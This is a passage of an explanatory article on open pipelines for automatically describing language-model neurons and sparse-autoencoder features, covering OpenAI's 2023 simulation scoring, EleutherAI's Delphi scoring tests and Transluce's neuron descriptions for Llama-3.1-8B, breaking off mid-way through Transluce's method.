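# Open pipelines for describing neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in plain language

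## What is a neuron description, and how did OpenAI produce them in 2023?

A neuron description is a short text, often a single phrase, that describes what makes one unit inside a language model become active. Two examples are "days of the week" and "years, specifically four-digit years". Both come from a collection that OpenAI released in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced the collection by having GPT-4 describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model. Researchers had long described individual neurons by hand, and automatic methods already existed for vision models, but using one language model to describe every neuron in another was new.

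Several groups outside the large AI companies have since built open versions of the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a software library called Delphi. Transluce, a research laboratory, trained small models to write the descriptions, and the website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions for many models. In all of this work, the subject model is the model under study, the explainer is the language model that writes the descriptions, and the scorer is the model that tests them.

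### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through the network's layers in order. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a GPT-type model, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

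The neurons described here are in the model's MLP layers. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation. Each neuron has one activation per token, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 activations for each neuron. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the large activations are positive. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in newer models with a gated design, such as Llama, activations can also be strongly negative, so one neuron may need two descriptions.

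GPT-2 XL, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need 25,600 hours, or close to 13 working years. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) later reported finding 16 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4, which would take one person more than 600 working years at the same pace.

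Many neurons are also hard to describe because they have no single meaning. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A neuron that responds to unrelated things as a result is called polysemantic. A description that must cover all of those things tends to be vague, as *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for such neurons, illustrates. To avoid this, the method has the explainer keep every plausible cue in its first draft, then splits the draft into components.

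A sparse autoencoder (SAE) deals with the same problem by changing the unit. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation vector for one token and b is a constant. Each d is a dictionary vector, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, called its activation. On any token, nearly all of the f's are zero. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, which makes them easier to describe than neurons, but a dictionary can hold far more features than the model has neurons. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so a method for describing neurons works on features almost unchanged.

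### From activations to a description

OpenAI began by running many texts through GPT-2 XL and recording each neuron's activation on each token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that it used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data. For each neuron, OpenAI then selected the 5 excerpts that contained the highest activations. Such excerpts are called exemplars. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also gives 5 exemplars per neuron, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report 50,000 texts and the top 20. OpenAI also tried random excerpts and found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from the highly activating ones.

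GPT-4 received the exemplars as a list, with a token, a tab and the token's activation on each line. OpenAI rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 was the neuron's maximum. The prompt also contained a few example lists, each paired with a good description. GPT-4 then wrote a description of the new neuron.

The list format makes prompts long. Lee and colleagues found that it uses about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Their average prompt was 2,338 tokens, and most of the models they used could take in only about 4,096. They also tried simpler layouts. One marked the strongly activating tokens with square brackets within the text, which shortened the prompt to 886 tokens. Another gave the plain text first, followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens.

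With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this second layout raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, and human raters preferred its descriptions by a wide margin. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the scores hardly changed (0.121 against 0.124). The first layout is evidently harder for a weaker model to use than for a strong one, so the choice of layout matters more with a small, cheap explainer. Both EleutherAI and Transluce later marked the active tokens inside running text.

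### Simulation

Nobody knows the right description of an ordinary neuron in advance, so Bills and colleagues judged a description by how well it helps predict the neuron's activity. A reader who knows only a good description should be able to look at a new text and say where the neuron will be active and how strongly. OpenAI also constructed 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns whose meaning was known in advance, and Transluce later used them as examples in its own prompts.

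A second language model, called the simulator, plays the role of this reader. In 2023 it was again GPT-4. The simulator receives the description and a text, without the true activations, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and OpenAI used the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "10" to calculate a weighted average, which need not be a whole number. For example, if the simulator gives a probability of 0.5 to "8", 0.3 to "10" and 0.2 to "0", the predicted activation is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.

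OpenAI implemented this in two ways.

- **Token by token.** The simulator receives a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the description and the text up to and including that token, and asks for its activation. A text of 64 tokens takes 64 requests.
- **All at once.** One prompt contains the whole text in the list format, with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. The simulator writes nothing. As it processes the prompt, it computes at each position the probabilities for what comes next, including the positions just before each "unknown". OpenAI read off the probabilities of "0" to "10" at those positions and so obtained all 64 predictions in one pass.

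In the all-at-once form, the simulator's input has "unknown" in place of its earlier predictions, so it can't use them to make later ones. It also can't use later tokens when it predicts the activation on an earlier one. The neuron's activation can't depend on later tokens either, because GPT-2 XL also reads from left to right.

Both forms need the simulator's token probabilities, and this requirement soon became a practical obstacle. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator because GPT-4's public interface did not return the probabilities. Choi and colleagues note that the requirement rules out most proprietary models. Models with downloadable weights have no such restriction, and researchers still use OpenAI's prompt with newer models of this kind. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes running the all-at-once version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.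 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) avoids the need for probabilities by asking its scorer, Google's Gemini Flash, to write out its numbers.

### The simulation score

The last step compares the predictions with the true activations. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

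r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Take an invented neuron with the description "cooking ingredients", and a text of five tokens:

| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| bought | 0 | 0 |
| some | 0 | 2 |
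| olive | 8 | 10 |
| oil | 10 | 6 |
| . | 0 | 0 |

Both columns have an average of 3.6. The products of the deviations add up to 75.2. The squared deviations add up to 99.2 for the true values and 75.2 for the predictions, so the score is 75.2 / √(99.2 × 75.2), or about 0.87. The score is high even though the simulator, which picked the right two tokens, put them in the wrong order of strength and gave a little activation to "some". Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation ignores scale. This is appropriate because a phrase like "cooking ingredients" doesn't indicate how large the activations should be.

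The score depends heavily on which texts are used. They have to be new, or a description could score well just by fitting the exemplars GPT-4 wrote it from. Most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample may contain hardly any activation to predict. With highly activating texts alone, a description that is far too broad can score well. OpenAI therefore reported "top-and-random" scores. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), each scoring set had 10 excerpts, 5 with top activations and 5 random ones. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on every token in all 10, and one correlation covers the whole set.

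Adding a second text to the example shows how the random texts work. This text has five tokens, is about laundry, and never activates the neuron. With the description "cooking ingredients", the simulator predicts 0 for all five tokens, and the score over all ten tokens rises slightly, to 0.90. If the description were instead "things people buy for the home", the simulator might make the same predictions on the first text, and so get the same score there, but predict 8 for "towel" in the second. The score over all ten tokens would then be only 0.70.

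But five random texts are a weak check. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only on "2000" and is given the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of five will is about half a percent, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score. Random texts catch descriptions that are much too broad but miss those that are slightly too broad, which is probably the more common mistake when a capable model writes the descriptions.

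Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their normal values, then repeats this with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is 1 minus the first distance divided by the second. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the constant average. This comes closer to what we want to know because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model, but it takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

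Because GPT-4 filled both roles, a description might also score well while meaning little to people. OpenAI checked the scores against human judgement and found that people tended to prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons, together with the code and a website for browsing them. It acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10, and the average for the whole network seems to be similar. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on random neurons from all 48 layers, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, and got an average of 0.12. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, well under one percent of the total, and added that most of the well-explained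 neurons were not very interesting.

A neuron can score low because GPT-4 missed a pattern, because the simulator misapplied a good description, or because no short phrase can capture the neuron's behaviour. The last cause appears to account for a large share of low scores, since scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Bills and colleagues looked for directions in the model's activations that were easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons, and had GPT-4 describe it. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the two steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions,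 since the procedure selected them for high scores. Still, the same explainer and simulator can evidently produce good scores when the unit is easier to describe, which is a large part of the case for describing SAE features.

Descriptions scored higher when OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revised the description based on the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainer models also wrote better-scoring descriptions, although GPT-4 still did worse than human writers.

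Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with the highest scores (0.8 or more). They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things that fit each description, and they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the cases their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the cases in which the neurons were active (recall). They also swapped activations between inputs to test whether the described neurons control the model's behaviour. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

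The audit is stricter than the simulation score in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, while a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. Some of the missing recall may therefore be weak activations that nobody set out to describe. Weak activations cannot explain the precision errors, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on a third of the cases its description covers does not match that description.

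### Cost, explainer size and label quality

The 2023 pipeline is the reference point for comparing the open ones on three measures, the first of which is cost. OpenAI described its procedure as "quite compute intensive". Much of the expense comes from the simulator, because a large model has to make predictions for hundreds of tokens for every description. EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods cost around $200,000 for 1.5 million features.

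The second issue is the size of the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions. In 2023, one of the strongest models available described the neurons of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This approach is of little use to people who want to study current models without paying for an even larger one, and it doesn't show how small an explainer can be before its descriptions get worse.

The third measure is the quality of labels, the descriptions published in databases such as Neuronpedia, and it is the hardest to compare. A simulation score depends on the simulator and the choice of texts as well as the description. Lee and colleagues took neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 describe them again with OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average score of only 0.23. Their simulator was weaker, they left out OpenAI's revision step, and some of the neurons had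 presumably scored above 0.35 by luck. If one pipeline scores 0.6 and another 0.15, we therefore can't conclude from the scores alone that the first writes better descriptions, unless both used the same simulator on the same kind of unit and the same mix of texts.

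## How does EleutherAI's library describe features and score the descriptions?

EleutherAI released its library in July 2024 as sae-auto-interp. It follows OpenAI's general procedure but is designed for SAE features instead of neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, would need tens of millions of descriptions. Simulation takes too much compute at that scale, so the library relies mainly on shorter tests.

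The paper is the main account of the method and appeared in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. EleutherAI has since renamed the library Delphi. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, still listed it under its old name in late January 2025.

Version 0.1.3, the current release as of April 2026, works with SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. According to EleutherAI's documentation, users can run the explainer and the scorer on their own hardware or through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. A single command runs the whole pipeline and reports how many texts the scorer classified correctly and incorrectly. The release also includes a modified copy of OpenAI's code for its simulation method.

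### From stored activations to a description

The subject model processes 10 million tokens in 256-token excerpts, and the library saves each nonzero activation with its position. Paulo and colleagues used text from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web pages.

Even 10 million tokens are too few for some features. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, 15 percent of the features were never active on this sample, and 30 percent were active at most 200 times. With text from the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1 percent and 15 percent. The pipeline can't describe a feature without recorded activations, so the choice of text partly determines which features get descriptions.

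For each feature, the explainer receives 40 exemplars of 32 tokens. Each exemplar is running text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of their activations. The prompt includes a few worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The explainer is instructed to write a short description without listing alternatives or mentioning the brackets.

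The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with its weights compressed to use less memory. The same model writes and scores the descriptions, as GPT-4 did in 2023, so the scores again need to be compared with human ratings.

An exemplar of 32 tokens is only about two dozen words. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes features with complex activation patterns harder to identify. If a feature depends on text several paragraphs earlier, the explainer never receives that text.

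### Descriptions as classifiers

EleutherAI's standard for a good description is less demanding than the one used in simulation. It holds that a reader should be able to use the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, so the description acts as a binary classifier.

Paulo and colleagues justify this by arguing that, because nearly all activations are zero, a crude predictor could already account for most of the variation. The predictor would give zero wherever it expects the feature to be inactive and the feature's average active value everywhere else. The drawback of their approach is that a description gets no credit for indicating which cases activate the feature more strongly.

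A description used as a classifier can be too broad or too narrow. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers phrases that do not activate the feature, such as "bus stop" and "stop talking". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Its precision is high, but its recall is low because it leaves out "won't stop".

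As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 texts in a collection contain "stop", of which 60 contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop". The last column of the table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active texts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. The figures are for a scorer that makes no mistakes of its own and for inactive texts drawn at random, none of which happens to contain "stop".

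| Description | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The test penalises the narrow description but gives the broad one a perfect score, even though nine out of ten texts the broad one covers do not activate the feature. EleutherAI criticises simulation for the same problem, because a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. It acknowledges that its own tests have the same bias toward recall, because their inactive texts are random too.

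### Detection and fuzzing

In detection scoring, the scorer receives the description and five unmarked texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In one worked example in the prompt, the description is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", so the scorer should answer 1 for a text about the Patriots' tight end and 0 for one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each text is independently equally likely to be active or inactive. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 random inactive ones. The detection score is the share of correct answers.

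The scorer writes only one digit per text, so detection takes much less compute than simulation and can cover a wider range of texts, including those that activate the feature only weakly. A description can score well by capturing what kind of text activates the feature, even if it doesn't help locate the active token. For example, a description of the general topic can do well even if the feature is active only on commas in texts about that topic.

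Fuzzing scoring tests the description against individual tokens. The scorer again receives five texts, now with some tokens between brackets, and has to decide for each text whether every marked token fits the description. The marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature in some texts and randomly chosen ones in others. The name comes from software testing, where programmers feed a program corrupted input to see where it fails.

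Fuzzing tests whether a description correctly identifies the active tokens, so the scorer can't succeed from the topic alone. The task is still easier than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the tokens itself. One feature in the paper, described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", has a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of only 0.19. A simulator has to predict which parts of a URL activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, most of the wrongly marked tokens are not in URLs, so the scorer can reject them without distinguishing between parts of a URL.

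Fuzzing also doesn't penalize the broad description of "stop". Every correct mark is on "stop", and random marks almost never are, so the scorer gets everything right.

A feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B shows most clearly why it helps to use both tests. It has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43. Its description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature is active on tokens such as "is needed" in "This is needed because". When the scorer gets the marked tokens, it correctly accepts them as linking verbs. When it gets whole texts without marks, it does slightly worse than guessing, because nearly every English text contains a linking verb and the description doesn't specify which ones count. Either score alone would be misleading, since the description would seem excellent or useless, when in fact it describes the tokens well and the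 contexts badly.

Fuzzing has had technical problems too. In its July 2024 experiments, EleutherAI found that the scorer mostly failed to reject wrongly marked texts, and suspected the task was too hard for the model. More recently, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined test items built with Delphi's code and found that the marks give away the answer. Every inactive text has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, but only 4.3 percent of the active texts do. A rule that accepts a text whenever this token is unmarked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.978 without using the description, and a rule that only counts the marks gets 0.944.

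It is unclear whether language models take advantage of this when scoring. On similar items from Neuronpedia, they rarely followed the position of the marks in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, but they were more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well. In the 2024 experiments, Paulo and colleagues also scored features with random descriptions and got a median fuzzing score of 0.51, close to chance. A scorer that relied on the marks would have done better, so the published scores probably reflect the descriptions. This control is worth repeating with the newer code.

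The same study found that 10 of each feature's 50 active test texts were also among the examples given to the explainer. This overlap gives every description a small advantage in both detection and fuzzing.

### Surprisal, embedding and generation

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer any questions. It uses a base model, meaning a language model without the later training that teaches it to follow instructions, and measures how probable a text becomes when the description precedes it:

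value = log p(text | description) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good description should raise the probability of active texts but have little effect on that of inactive ones. For example, the description "text related to banking" makes a sentence about a bank's branches easier to predict, but not a sentence about football. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen active text has a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

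Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. An embedding model with 400 million parameters converts the description and each text into vectors, and the similarity between their vectors indicates how closely the text matches the description. The score is again the AUC. No model has to generate text, so this is potentially the fastest of the tests and could cover far more texts per feature. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores.

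Both methods depend on the text as a whole, so they suit features that respond to a topic but are poor at judging descriptions of features that respond to single words. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "plus" in phrases such as "plus installation and construction costs". Its description is about logical operators and conjunctions, and the simulator uses it to pick out "plus" correctly, which gives a score of 0.73. The embedding score is 0.43, because a sentence about construction costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

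The opposite also happens with a feature whose description mentions "direction, movement, or progression", which has an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. The active texts tend to involve motion, which is enough for a high embedding score, but the simulator predicts activity on the wrong words. Despite the high embedding score, nobody could use this description to find the active tokens.

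In generation scoring, a language model writes ten new texts from the description alone, the subject model processes them, and the score is the number that activate the feature. This is the only one of these tests that checks for false positives without a set of inactive texts. For example, given the description "the word 'stop'", the language model might write "the bus stop was empty", which would not activate the feature and would therefore lower the score.

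Generation has the opposite weakness to detection. If the model wrote texts from the description "'stop' after 'don't'", they would all contain "don't stop" and activate the feature, so this narrow description would get a perfect score. EleutherAI points out that the broad description can also avoid a low score if the model happens to write only sentences with "don't stop". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also conclude that tests based on generated texts favour descriptions that are too specific.

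EleutherAI tried generation scoring on 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features in 2024. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the texts a model wrote from them did not activate the feature. Either the descriptions left out a necessary part of the context or the model was poor at writing examples, but the experiment did not show which.

### Agreement between the scores and with people

Paulo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings covering 81 descriptions and 700 text excerpts. They also compared the scores with each other on 800 descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B, using rank correlations, which depend only on how each score orders the descriptions.

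| | Human ratings | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Surprisal | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | – | 0.79 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.79 | – |

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and do no measurably worse. Fuzzing agrees with people somewhat better than simulation does, and detection about equally well, but with only 81 descriptions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could easily be chance. The gap between these three scores and the other two, surprisal and embedding, is larger and probably real, so those two are better suited to quick comparisons than to judging a particular description.

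Detection and simulation agree with people to the same degree but correlate only 0.44 with each other. They evidently capture different parts of what people look for, since detection tests whether the description fits the text and simulation tests whether it fits the token. Fuzzing correlates well with both. Surprisal and embedding correlate most closely with each other, as expected, because both use the whole text.

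Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes by the simulator. When Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a subset of 100 features, the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38.

Fuzzing scores agree best with people, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found them the least stable when a description is paraphrased. The paper scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. On its scale, 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When the description's wording changed but its meaning stayed the same, detection reached 0.82 on one subject model and 0.93 on the other, while fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27.

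Detection also did badly across different random draws of active texts, with values of 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another little more than chance would produce. The study used only 320,000 tokens per collection (10,000 texts of 32 tokens), compared with Delphi's 10 million, and it ran its own versions of the tests with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Delphi's scores may therefore be steadier. Still, the average over several hundred features is much more reliable than any single feature's score.

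### What a balanced test hides

For the 131,000-feature SAE, the median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama text and 0.76 on text from the Pile. For an SAE with random weights, the median was 0.54. Paulo and colleagues also scored the model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token as active, and got 0.59. The explainer, scorer and test were the same for features and neurons, so this result supports describing features instead of neurons.

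A low detection score, like a low simulation score, may be due to the description or to the feature itself. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) see this ambiguity as a flaw in the whole approach and propose measures of interpretability that need no written descriptions.

A score of 0.76 sounds respectable, but it comes from a test in which half of the texts are active. Most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data. How often a description is right in practice depends on this share, which statisticians call the base rate. If p is the share of texts in which the feature is active, t the share of active texts that the scorer accepts, and f the share of inactive texts that it wrongly accepts, then the precision is

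precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 76 percent accuracy means equal error rates on both classes, so that t is 0.76 and f is 0.24, and that the feature is active in 0.1 percent of texts. In a million texts, the feature is active in 1,000, and the scorer flags 760 of them. It also flags 24 percent of the other 999,000, or 239,760. The feature is therefore active in 760 of the 240,520 flagged texts, or about 0.3 percent.

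Real error rates are unlikely to be equal, and a feature that is active on 0.1 percent of tokens will appear in a larger share of texts. If it appeared in 1 percent of texts, precision would be about 3 percent, which is still very low. For half of the flagged texts to be correct at a base rate of 0.1 percent, the scorer would have to wrongly accept fewer than one inactive text in a thousand, an error rate too small to measure with 100 inactive texts.

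EleutherAI ran into this problem in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). The paper trained a transcoder on one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, and replaced the transcoder's activations with predictions that Llama 3 8B made from the descriptions. Exactly 32 of the transcoder's 32,768 features were active on any token. Even if the predictions were right for 99 percent of the inactive features, there would be about 320 false activations per token, ten times the number of true ones. The predictions were right for only around 80 percent of inactive features, which implies more than 6,000 false activations per token.

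Rescaling the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be removed many false activations, but also some true ones. Even then, the model did about as badly as it would have with the layer's output set to zero. A stronger scorer than Llama 3 8B might have made fewer mistakes. Features with higher detection scores had fewer errors of both kinds, so the score helps to rank descriptions, even if its level is misleading.

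The choice of statistic also matters. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by adding random inputs to a correct description until it covered twice as many inputs. A sound measure should then give the description a lower score. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent of the neurons tested, and OpenAI's measure, the correlation on top-and-random texts, for only 60 percent. AUC also failed the test. If a unit is active on 0.1 percent of inputs, doubling the coverage cuts precision to 50 percent but lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

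F1, which combines precision and recall, and ordinary correlation over uniformly sampled inputs both passed the test. Delphi reports F1 scores, but F1 detects a broad description only if the feature is active in a realistic share of the sampled texts. If it is active in half of them, the description "the word 'stop'" would also get a perfect F1. A realistic sample has to be large, because a feature with a base rate of 0.1 percent is active in only about 100 of every 100,000 random texts.

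A cheaper remedy is to choose inactive texts that are likely to cause mistakes. In 2024, EleutherAI tried texts that activate similar features, those whose dictionary vectors point in nearly the same direction. But similar features are often active on the same text, and the method didn't fully account for this. The current release can optionally search for inactive texts that are similar in meaning to the active ones. It also shows the explainer some of these texts, by default up to 5 alongside 15 active ones, so that the description is less likely to include what both groups share. A few texts with "bus stop" or "stop talking" would show that the description of the "stop" feature is too broad, although a search by meaning may not find texts that share only a word. Scores from such a test will be lower than scores from random texts, and the two are not comparable.

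It is still unclear how common overly broad descriptions are. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check on some features. Language models turned the features' descriptions into search patterns, and the researchers compared the patterns' matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5 percent, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns work best for features tied to particular words, so overly broad descriptions may well be more common for features with more abstract meanings.

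## How did Transluce get a small open model to describe neurons?

EleutherAI made scoring cheaper by replacing simulation with simpler tests, while Transluce kept simulation but trained a small model to do it. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. They also trained a copy of this model to write neuron descriptions.

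For each neuron, Transluce collected exemplars, had an explainer write many candidate descriptions, and used the small simulator to pick the best one. It then trained new explainers on the chosen descriptions to reduce the number of attempts needed.

### Two descriptions per neuron

The activation of a neuron in Llama is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the vector that enters the MLP, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two lists of weights. Each dot stands for a weighted sum. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate for the second. The second factor can be positive or negative. If w₁ · z is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7 when w₂ · z is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. When the activation is negative, the layer subtracts the neuron's output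 vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

Transluce therefore collected separate exemplars for each neuron's highest and lowest activations and produced a description for each set, 917,504 descriptions in total. The two sets are often related. For example, one neuron's activation is highest on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and lowest on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. A single description such as "regions of the United States" would fit both sets but would not show which texts raise the activation and which lower it.

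### Exemplars and the three sets of texts

Transluce took the texts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and from a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. It wanted exemplars from both because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on web text before it was trained to chat.

Each text has up to 95 tokens. The first 30 are the standard Llama chat header, and the rest come from the beginning of a conversation or from a random place in a web page, so the model processes web text as if a user had typed it. Because Transluce took only the beginnings of conversations, a neuron that responds to something late in a long chat may have few suitable exemplars.

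Choi and colleagues split the texts into three sets of equal size, each with equal numbers of chat and web texts. They gave the explainer exemplars from the training set, used the validation set to choose between candidate descriptions, and used the test set to check the chosen description on texts that hadn't been used to choose it.

This check matters because the description chosen from many candidates may have scored highest partly by luck on the validation texts. For 100 random neurons, scores on the validation and test sets differed by only 0.04 on average, so luck played a small part. Scoring the best descriptions of all neurons on the test set would have taken 116 GPU hours, so most of the scores that Transluce reports come from the validation set.

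### Choosing the best of many candidates

Transluce first used GPT-4o-mini, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, as the explainer. Its prompt contained 10 to 20 exemplars with double curly brackets around the strongly active tokens, a format that scored better than OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. The prompt also included one worked example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles. Transluce varied the exemplars and the worked example between attempts to make the candidate descriptions differ more.

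The simulator then predicted the neuron's activations on 25 validation texts, which gave each candidate description a simulation score. Twenty of these texts were the neuron's top exemplars and five were random, whereas OpenAI had used five of each. Overly broad descriptions lose points on the random texts, which make up only a fifth of Transluce's set.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with neuron 8883 in layer 31, for which they list five candidates. The table gives them in shortened form.

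| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "EB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain "delimited terms", especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The exemplars include a legal notice in capitals with the word "ABLE", a software report marked "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence with "stabilito" and a Russian one with "наборов". They share a sequence of letters but no subject. The candidate about capital letters is partly right but leaves out the lower-case fragments. The one about stability is wrong because the pattern is in the spelling, not the meaning. The "delimited terms" are apparently just the brackets that Transluce put around the active tokens.

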